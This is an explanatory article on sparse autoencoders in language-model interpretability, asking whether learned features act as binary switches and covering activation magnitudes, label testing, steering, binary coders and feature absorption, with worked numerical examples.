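# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Behave as On/Off Switches?

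## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would make it a switch?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. An SAE can have anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of features, nearly all of which are zero on a given piece of text. Researchers give a feature a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code", which makes it easy to think of the feature as a switch. In that view, the concept is present when the feature is on, and turning the feature on or off adds the concept to the model's behaviour or removes it.

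The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this view when it credits a recent SAE design with "near-binary on-off feature behavior". Alibaba's Qwen team applies the view in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs it released for its own language models. To compare benchmarks, the team records which features are active on each test question, but not how strongly. It also suppresses a "Chinese-language" feature to stop a model from slipping into Chinese partway through an English answer.

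### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a vector (a list of numbers) at every token position. These numbers are the model's activations. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

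Most neurons in language models, the individual units within a layer, do not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation vector extends in that direction. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A space of 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks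 use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, and so responds to many unrelated things.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training a network small enough to draw to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored extra ones in directions that were not at right angles, so they interfered with each other. For example, five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a full-strength signal along one also registers as a signal of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. If concepts seldom occur together, the network can remove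 most of this interference by subtracting a little from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

In the toy data from this early work, a concept was usually absent, and when present it could take any value between 0 and 1. So the toy model that motivated SAEs has a clear off state but no single on state. Superposition is also not the only source of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained some models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the units still mixed concepts.

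They show why with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron responds to a mix of contexts, so a unit can be perfectly binary and still not represent a single concept.

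The word "feature" causes some confusion because Elhage and colleagues use it for the properties a network represents, while SAE papers often use it for the units an SAE learns. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the learned units "latents" to keep the two apart. Using "feature" for the learned unit and "concept" for the property it is supposed to stand for preserves the same distinction. Whether a feature matches its concept is then an empirical question.

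### Encoding and decoding

If an activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock by looking for a large set of directions of which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any vector. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and returns $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

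The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, a number that is never negative, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which stays the same whatever the input. The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the biases $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are further numbers that training adjusts. Training usually minimises a loss of the form

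$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, $S$ penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Nothing in this loss mentions concepts, labels or the model's behaviour. If features turn out to be meaningful, that is a discovery about the activations and not something the training procedure asked for.

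The function $\sigma$ selects which features are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compares the common choices. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU SAEs are typically trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. This penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it also makes the nonzero activations too small. TopK keeps the $k$ largest inputs and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty, but whether a feature is on depends on how its input compares with those of other features on the same token. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature, zeroes inputs below it and leaves those above it unchanged. Training penalises the number of active features, and the average of that number over tokens is called L0.

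JumpReLU is the design described in the textbook as near-binary. The description is partly right, because a JumpReLU activation is either zero or at least $\theta$. But it can take any value above $\theta$, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues present the threshold as a way to separate which features are active from how strongly they are active.

For example, suppose the activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Let the rows of the encoder matrix equal these directions, and let all biases be zero. If $x = (3, 0.5)$, its dot products with the rows are 3, 2.2 and −2.1.

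With a ReLU, the activations are 3, 2.2 and 0, and the decoder returns $3d_1 + 2.2d_2 = (4.32, 1.76)$, a poor copy of $x$. Feature 2 is on mostly because its direction overlaps with feature 1's. With JumpReLU thresholds of 2.5, or with TopK and $k = 1$, only feature 1 stays on. The decoder then returns $(3, 0)$, with a reconstruction error of $(0, 0.5)$. A ReLU SAE could also turn feature 2 off with a bias of −2.2, but then every genuine activation of feature 2 would be 2.2 too low.

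Real SAEs differ from this mainly in scale. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 3 models have 16 thousand to 1 million features, with target L0 values between 10 and 150. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) was trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and has 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

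### Where labels come from

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues, for example, show passages from the 20 that most strongly activate each feature they discuss.

Researchers use language models to describe features when there are millions of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed a model 40 short passages per feature, with the activating tokens marked. The model wrote a one-line description of each feature, at a cost of about 200 dollars per million features. Labels written from only the passages with the strongest activations were specific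 but often failed to cover the feature's weaker activations, while labels written from passages spread evenly across all activation strengths could be too vague to be useful. Bricken and colleagues had noticed a related problem with neurons, many of which seem to have one meaning until one examines their weaker activations.

A label is therefore a hypothesis, and several automated methods can test it. In simulation, a second model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. Detection takes less compute because the second model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether particular marked tokens activate it.

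Paulo and colleagues defend the cheaper tests by arguing that a good label should work as a binary classifier of active and inactive passages. They add that features are off so often that a predictor with two outputs (zero, or the feature's average when on) could capture most of the variation. This is a reasonable way to save money, but a high score is not evidence that a feature has only two states, because the tests don't measure how strongly it activates.

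Scores depend heavily on the passages in the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, gives the judge 14 passages per feature: two that activate it most, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten at random. For a rare feature, the ten random passages will almost always be inactive, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about 10 of the 14. Random passages are also easy to reject. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scores well for this unit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a harder variant, in which the judge must also reject passages where the feature is off but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

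A label can also fail in the opposite direction, when new text written to fit it does not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two such cases from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. One feature was labeled as web development, but texts on that subject did not activate it; it responds to the programming language Dart. Another was labeled as third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases show how a label can describe every passage the labeler saw and still be wrong, but they were hand-picked and give no failure rate.

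*Semantic Regexes* (2025) sorts the available tests of feature labels by the error each catches. Writing new passages from the label exposes labels that are too broad, and using the label to recognise passages known to activate the feature exposes labels that are too narrow. Comparing the label with what the model writes under an intervention checks the feature's effect instead. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that all label scores are indirect, since a low score may reflect a poor label for a clear feature.

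There is some evidence that labels written from a feature's inputs also describe its effects on outputs. Bricken and colleagues gave a model the label of a feature or neuron and asked which next tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The labels therefore contain information about effects but leave a good deal out.

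### Turning features off and on

To test effects directly, researchers edit the activations while the model runs. Write the original vector as the reconstruction plus whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, $x = \hat{x} + e$. Ablation sets one activation to zero, clamping fixes it at a chosen value $c$, and in both cases the careful procedure puts $e$ back afterwards. Everything except feature $i$ then cancels, which leaves simple formulas for the edited vector $x'$:

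$$\text{ablation:}\quad x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$\text{clamping:}\quad x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

$$\text{adding a direction:}\quad x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

In the example above, with JumpReLU, ablating feature 1 turns $(3, 0.5)$ into $(0, 0.5)$. Clamping feature 2 to 5 gives $(6, 4.5)$, and adding $5d_2$ gives the same result because feature 2 was off. On a token where feature 2 was already at 4, clamping it to 5 would add only $d_2$, not $5d_2$.

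Steering means changing a model's behaviour by clamping or adding. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token position and measure $c$ in multiples of the largest activation they observed, as in their Golden Gate Bridge experiment. They also use negative values, which the encoder can never produce. *Qwen-Scope* describes a negative $\alpha$ as suppressing a feature, but only $\alpha = -f_i(x)$ turns the feature off. A more negative $\alpha$ takes the activation below zero, as does any negative $\alpha$ on a token where the feature was already off.

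The reason for keeping $e$ is that reconstructions are far from perfect. Those of Templeton and colleagues explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave up to a third unexplained. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model's predictions fell to the level one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. (On an older yardstick, which compares the damage with that from wiping out the layer's activations altogether, the same SAE scores 98.2%.)

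If an experimenter replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction, sets one feature to zero, and compares the result with the untouched model, most of the difference may come from the replacement rather than the feature. Keeping the error term $e$ avoids this. The experimenter can instead compare the reconstruction before and after the feature is set to zero, since both versions have the same reconstruction error. This also isolates the feature's effect, but in a model that already works less well.

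### Four requirements for a switch

The switch picture bundles together several claims that one can test separately. For a feature to behave as a switch, four things would have to hold:

1. Its activation has two states. It is either zero or at one "on" level, or if the level varies, the variation makes no difference.
2. It is on exactly when its concept is present. It stays off when the concept is absent (specificity) and comes on whenever the concept occurs (sensitivity).
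3. It is a stable, indivisible unit. Another SAE trained on the same activations, with a different random start or dictionary size, should find the same feature and not a different carving of the same territory.
4. Intervening on it has the effect its label suggests, in every context. Ablation removes the concept from the model's behaviour, and clamping the feature on adds it.

Researchers have tested versions of most of these separately. Bricken and colleagues checked specificity, sensitivity, downstream effect and recurrence in a second model for a handful of features chosen because they were easy to check. Templeton and colleagues, working with more abstract concepts, tried to establish only specificity and influence on behaviour. They explain that sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept. A feature that is on exactly when its concept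 is present needs both specificity and sensitivity, but sensitivity has had less support from the start. Absorption can undermine sensitivity, because a general feature stays off when a more specific one has taken over its direction.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, similarly divide the idea of a unit into two conditions, that each feature represents one concept and that each concept has one feature. A dictionary can meet either condition without the other. If it has fewer features than concepts, some features must mix concepts or some concepts must be missing. If it has more, the extra features must be unused or duplicates. The splitting of one feature into several narrower ones in a larger SAE also raises the question of how many features there should be. Zhang and Wang add that even a dictionary meeting all their criteria need not support interventions, since that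 depends on how later layers use the feature in a given context.

Any of the four can hold without the others. The neuron in the loss calculation has two states but doesn't represent a single concept. A feature could be active on all Arabic text and nothing else, yet vary in strength from token to token. It could also detect its concept perfectly but have no effect, if no later layer uses its direction. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse, a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation although no simple description of the input predicts when it activates. A feature might also appear in every SAE trained on a model yet cover two unrelated concepts, if the model stores both along one direction.

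Suppressing the Qwen team's Chinese-language feature removed stray Chinese from an English answer, which is evidence that the feature has its labelled effect on that prompt. But the result would be just as likely if the feature missed half of all Chinese text, if a larger SAE split it into five features, or if weaker suppression would have removed only some of the Chinese.

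## Are features simply on or off, or do they carry amounts?

A feature's activation shows whether the feature is on (nonzero) and, if so, how strongly. We can write it as a product, $f_i(x) = g_i(x)\,m_i(x)$, where the gate $g_i$ is 0 or 1 and the magnitude $m_i$ is a positive number. The first requirement for a switch is that only the gate matters, so that we could replace all of a feature's magnitudes with a single constant and lose nothing.

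### Separating the gate from the magnitude

In a ReLU SAE, the same threshold affects both whether a feature is on and how large its activation is, so a bias that keeps the feature off when its concept is absent also lowers its activation when the concept is present. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose the activation vector's projection onto a feature's encoder direction scatters around zero when the concept is absent and around some higher value when it is present. Getting the magnitudes right requires a threshold of zero, but then the feature comes on in half the cases where the concept is absent.

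JumpReLU avoids this by measuring magnitudes from a starting point that can lie below the threshold. The published version of the same work, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), avoids it differently. A Gated SAE has one encoder that selects which features are on and a second that sets their magnitudes, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. This stopped the penalty from shrinking the activations, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. The features were about as interpretable as before. In a blind comparison on a scale from 0 to 2, human raters scored Gated features 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

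A Gated SAE's two encoders share one direction per feature to save parameters. They differ only in scale and bias, which makes the Gated SAE mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. The gate and the magnitude both come from the same reading $z$, so they are not independent measurements. The gate only shows whether $z$ is above the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that a JumpReLU threshold stops moving during training when a feature that is only just on reduces the squared reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average, where $\lambda$ is the penalty the loss adds for each active feature. In the simplest case, the decoder direction has length one and the feature supplies exactly what the reconstruction lacks. An activation of $a$ then removes $a^2$ from the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 raises the feature's weakest nonzero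 activation from 1 to 2 without any change in the concept, so the threshold doesn't necessarily mark where the concept begins.

### What activation histograms show

If a feature were a true switch, a histogram of its activations would have one spike at zero, another at its "on" level, and nothing in between. The best-documented test is of an Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues found by training a ReLU SAE on a one-layer transformer. Arabic script is convenient because a program can recognise it from the characters. Bricken and colleagues estimated how much more likely each token was in Arabic text than in text generally, and compared this score with the feature's activation.

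Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Activations continue down to just above zero, with no gap between "off" and "on", and a token is more likely to be Arabic when the activation is stronger.

Converting these percentages to odds shows roughly how much the gate and the magnitude each contribute. The odds that a random token is Arabic are about 1 to 770. Learning that the feature is on raises them to about 4 to 1, a factor of more than 3,000. Learning the magnitude as well can lower them to 1 to 3 or raise them to 49 to 1. For this feature, the gate provides most of the evidence about whether a token is Arabic, but someone who looks only at the gate can't tell a token that probably isn't Arabic from one that almost certainly is.

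Weak activations are noisier, but they add little to the reconstruction. When Bricken and colleagues weighted tokens by how strongly they activated the Arabic feature, Arabic text accounted for most of the total. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its Arabic feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, which suggests that some of the noise comes from the particular training run. Weak activations can also be correct when a test counts them as errors. A feature for DNA sequences often disagreed with a test that looked for strings of A, T, C and G, but in nearly all of the disagreements they examined, the text was DNA in a format the test missed, or a prefix such as "5'-" that normally comes before a sequence.

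The magnitude of a feature's activation also affects the model's output. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, more so where the feature was strongly active than where it was about half as active. This is expected in a one-layer transformer, where a feature's effect on the logits is almost proportional to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues offer only heuristic arguments that larger activations have larger effects.

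Histograms from JumpReLU SAEs always have a gap between zero and the threshold. The SAE creates this gap by setting every reading that falls there to zero, so it isn't evidence that the readings form two groups. During training, only readings within a narrow window around the threshold affect where it moves, so a threshold in the middle of a wide gap that was empty even before this step would get no training signal.

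A feature can also be on for several concepts and differ only in how strongly it activates for each. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of JumpReLU features on news stories in four categories (world, sports, business and science). Some features had almost the same distribution in every category, while others had partly or clearly separate ones. A measure that recorded only on or off would not distinguish the two kinds of feature.

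They then scored the separation from 0 to 1. The average on the news stories was 0.37 for the neurons of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 0.65 for an SAE with 16 thousand features, and 0.71 for one with 65 thousand. These averages don't measure the effect of magnitude alone, because a feature that is active for only one category automatically scores 1.

### Intensity or confidence?

If magnitudes carry information, they may indicate how much of a concept is present. An informal note by the researcher Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines a linear representation by two properties. The first is that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. The second is "intensity as scaling"; under this definition, moving along a concept's direction changes how much of the concept there is but not which concept it is. Hewitt (2026) disputes this definition in *Do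 Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, having found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

Under Olah's definition, a feature's magnitude can represent either the intensity of a concept or the model's confidence that it is present. In Olah's example, the model tends to add a smaller multiple of the "Monday" direction when a text is probably, but not certainly, about Monday. Olah says in a footnote that some concepts may be truly binary, taking only the values 0 and 1, and suggests memorised items as a candidate. But Olah adds that a model can be uncertain even about a binary property, which often makes the representation continuous again.

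Arabic script is an example of that last point. A character either belongs to the script or doesn't, so the feature's activation can't be measuring how Arabic a token is. Confidence fits the histogram better, since the share of Arabic tokens rises with activation. But interference predicts much the same pattern. If other concepts' directions overlap slightly with this one, they will produce many weak false readings and very few strong ones. Deciding between the two would require checking whether weak activations occur mainly on tokens whose script the model can't confidently classify, which the histogram doesn't show.

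### How many levels are needed?

Even if magnitudes matter, they may not need to be very precise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active feature, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each magnitude takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

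$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and magnitudes rounded to 7 bits (128 levels), this comes to 1,405 bits. Naming the active features takes about 950 of these and their magnitudes about 455. By this count the gates make up two thirds of the description, although the 7 bits are an assumption and not a measured requirement.

Researchers tested how much precision activations need in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. After training, they rounded the activations into bins and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Using roughly 5 bits per active feature, or 32 levels, raised the mean squared error by about 0.0001, against a target error of 0.015, so most of the decimal places in an activation are dispensable in these SAEs. But digits are far simpler than language, so language features may need more levels.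 The result also doesn't show whether fewer than 32 levels would be enough for digits.

Enlarging the dictionary can also remove the need for magnitudes. At the extreme, every possible activation vector has its own entry, so exactly one feature is on at a time and its strength never varies. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this case for GPT-2 with texts of 128 tokens. Their formula gives about 2,000 bits per token (they print 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them). With either figure, the message is longer than the ordinary SAE's, and the features are just a list of memorised cases.

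### Forcing activations to zero or one

A stronger reason to distrust magnitudes is that a label usually describes a feature's strong activations, while the decoder uses the exact value on every token. The training loss rewards any use of that value that improves the reconstruction, so a feature can represent one thing when strong and contribute to unrelated reconstructions when weak. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe this as smuggling uninterpretable information through the activation strengths. For example, one feature responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, and to a wide variety of ordinary text below that.

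If the magnitudes carry hidden information, removing them should stop this. Quirke and colleagues took TopK models and replaced every positive activation with 1. A step function has no useful slope for training, so they used the slope of a smooth curve when computing updates. They tested ordinary SAEs but focused on skip-transcoders, which predict the output of one of the model's internal blocks from its input and add a linear shortcut from input to output. Most experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with three training runs per setting.

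The binary versions reconstructed the activations less well, and they hurt next-token prediction more when Quirke and colleagues replaced the model's original block with them. So the magnitudes carried information that the model used, and training with two levels from the start didn't recover all of it.

Whether binary features seemed more interpretable than continuous ones depended on how the features were weighted. A language model labeled 400 features from each transcoder and was then tested on telling active passages from inactive ones. With every feature counted equally, binary features matched or beat continuous ones in the fuzzing test at every layer and every value of $k$. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire, the advantage disappeared, and continuous features were often slightly ahead.

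The reason was a group of binary features that fire extremely often. At layer 9, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, with no recognisable theme, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved the information from the weak activations into these features. They also "suspect but cannot prove" that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to eliminate, and they don't recommend binary coders for most purposes.

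Other results in the same paper favor the binary versions. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. This was a single training run, so it isn't decisive, but it makes the negative conclusion less certain. Binary features also beat continuous ones at three of the four layers tested when a simple classifier had to recognise concepts from a few features, possibly because detecting a concept requires much less information than reconstructing an activation. (The text describes this as a loss for the binary version before fine-tuning, but the figures show it behind only at the first layer.)

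The very frequent features can be explained without assuming that mixing is inevitable. If $k$ is fixed and magnitudes are unavailable, training can put more information into the code by using features that are on more often. A two-state unit that is on for one token in a thousand conveys only about 0.01 bits per token, while one that is on half the time conveys a full bit.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a different binary design in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, adding a penalty on the information content of the activations across each training batch. None of their features has a very high firing rate. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, they found 5,464 active features, compared with 3,417 for a TopK SAE.

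So binary activations don't inevitably produce frequent, meaningless features. But without magnitudes, the average interpretability score was still lower than the TopK SAE's at all five layers tested (0.36 against 0.44 at layer 11), and Cho and colleagues list the remaining reconstruction error as a limitation. They also expect continuous properties, such as colour values, to split into several binary features. Quirke and colleagues instead suggest a dictionary that mixes binary and continuous features, ideally in proportions that depend on the data.

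### What a threshold can discard

A threshold is good at removing weak readings, and in the simple case above, removing each one adds less than $\lambda$ to the squared error. However, it can't separate two groups of readings that overlap. Raising the Arabic feature's threshold to 5 would make 98% of its active tokens Arabic, but it would also turn the feature off on every Arabic token where its reading was below 5. No threshold can keep every Arabic token and exclude all the others, because the same weak reading can occur on both.

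A threshold also doesn't remove the variation above it. That requires a second step, rounding, and the binary experiments suggest that rounding every active value to a single level makes a language model's predictions worse. The Qwen team compares benchmarks by which features are on. This is easier to defend than rebuilding activations from the same record would be, because the comparison needs only evidence that a concept occurs somewhere in the text, while rebuilding activations requires the amounts.

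## Does a feature fire whenever its concept is present?

Two numbers measure how close a feature comes to the second requirement for a switch. Precision is the share of a feature's active tokens on which the concept is present (81% for the Arabic script feature), and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is high only when both are:

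$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers label a feature by reading passages where it fires. This lets them learn a good deal about its precision, but they can't measure its recall because they never see the passages it misses. Measuring recall requires a concept whose every instance can be identified without the SAE.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word as their test concept. A program can check the letter, and Gemma 2 2B usually names it correctly when a prompt shows a few solved examples (such as "tartan has the first letter: T") before asking about a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space. They then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest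 to the probe's, using Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on this model.

### The missing "short"

In one of these SAEs (layer 3, 16 thousand features, L0 of 59), feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, which is possible even with many misses, since a feature with perfect precision would reach that score with a recall of only 0.68. In a prompt made of S words, the feature was on for every word except "short". The model can spell "short", and the probe correctly classifies it as an S word, so the activations contained the information that it starts with S.

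On that token, a different feature, 1085, was active. It fires on variants of one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so its natural label has nothing to do with spelling. But its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. A feature's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe's. Feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as feature 6510 normally does.

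Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. They repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction from feature 1085's decoder direction, and the large effect disappeared. So the model relied on the small "starts with S" component of the "short" feature to name the letter.

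In feature absorption, a general feature stays off even though its concept is present, and a more specific feature supplies the general feature's direction as well as its own.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

The same thing happens in a setting simple enough to work out by hand. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four concepts at right angles to one another, each with strength 1 when present. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features learned one feature per concept. They then made one of the rarer concepts (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), just as every "short" also starts with S. The SAE now learned a parent feature that turned off whenever the child was present, and a child feature whose decoder direction combined the parent and the child. It still learned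 a separate feature for each of the two unrelated concepts.

To see why, let $p$ and $c$ be the parent's and child's directions, each of length one. Leaving the unrelated concepts aside, the activation vector is $0$ in 75% of inputs, $p$ in 20% and $p + c$ in 5%. An SAE with separate features for $p$ and $c$ needs one active feature for $p$ and two for $p + c$, so its expected L0 is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

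With absorption, the child feature's direction is $p + c$ and the parent feature stays off whenever the child is present. One active feature is then enough in both cases:

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, so a loss that penalises the number of active features favours absorption.

With an L1 penalty, the saving also depends on how long the decoder directions are. SAEs usually keep them at length one. The child feature's direction is then $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and it needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild $p + c$. The expected L1 cost is $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$, compared with 0.30 for separate features. (The proof in the paper lets the child's direction have length $\sqrt{2}$, which brings the cost down to 0.25.)

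The proof also shows that an SAE can reach absorption gradually. Suppose the parent feature has encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$, while the child feature has encoder direction $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ anywhere from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption). On the input $p + c$, the parent feature's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the child's is 1, and the reconstruction is still exact:

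$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The expected L1 penalty is $0.20 + 0.05(2 - \delta)$, so even a small increase in $\delta$ lowers it. L0 stays at 0.30 until $\delta$ reaches 1, because the parent feature still fires, however weakly. The proof compares only SAEs of this form, so it doesn't rule out another solution with a lower loss, but the trained toy SAE did reach full absorption.

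Absorption also helps TopK SAEs, even though they have no sparsity penalty. When one feature represents what would otherwise take two, the SAE can use the freed place among its $k$ active features to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy TopK SAE with 12 concepts. In all of these cases, the dictionary with absorption scores better on the training objective, so there is no reason to expect longer training or more data to remove absorption.

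Absorption can also be partial. When the parent concept's strength varied a little from input to input, the child feature could no longer supply exactly the right amount of it, so the parent feature supplied the rest. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent feature's activation was 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent concept occurred alone. It fell to 0.12 when the parent concept's strength was 0.9 and to zero when it was 0.75. In another run, where the child concept occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature's activation was 0.67 when both were present. A value like 0.22 is the amount of the parent concept that the child feature leaves out, rather than the concept's intensity or the model's confidence in it.

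### What absorption does to a switch

The toy example also shows what happens when someone turns these features on or off. When an input contains both concepts, the activation vector is $p + c$, the parent feature is off, and the child feature is on.

- Ablating the parent feature subtracts nothing, so the vector is still $p + c$ and the parent concept is still fully present.
- Ablating the child feature leaves $0$, which removes both concepts.
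- Clamping the parent feature to its usual value of 1 gives $2p + c$, which doubles a concept that was already there.

Similarly, turning off feature 6510 would not affect the model's knowledge that "short" starts with S, but turning off feature 1085 removes that knowledge, presumably along with whatever else the feature represents about the word. Someone who turned off feature 1085 to remove only the word's meaning would also damage the model's knowledge of its spelling, and could not tell this from the feature's label.

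Chanin and colleagues set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this moved a substantial amount of the model's probability from the true letter to the new one on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better in SAEs with 16 thousand features than in those with 65 thousand. Absorption would leave some words unaffected by the edit, but Chanin and colleagues didn't check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

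Absorption also makes an inactive feature weaker evidence that its concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about this with features meant to track bias or deception, where users need to rely on that evidence.

### Counting absorbed tokens

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they compute for each letter as follows:

1. Find the letter's main features. Start with the single feature that best predicts the letter, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score of the combined prediction by more than 0.03. This prevents harmless divisions, such as one feature for "L" and another for "l", from counting as misses.
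2. Collect the tokens on which all the main features are off but the linear probe gets the letter right. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each feature on the correct letter's logit relative to the others. They use integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than ablating the features one by one.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.
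5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens on which the probe is right.

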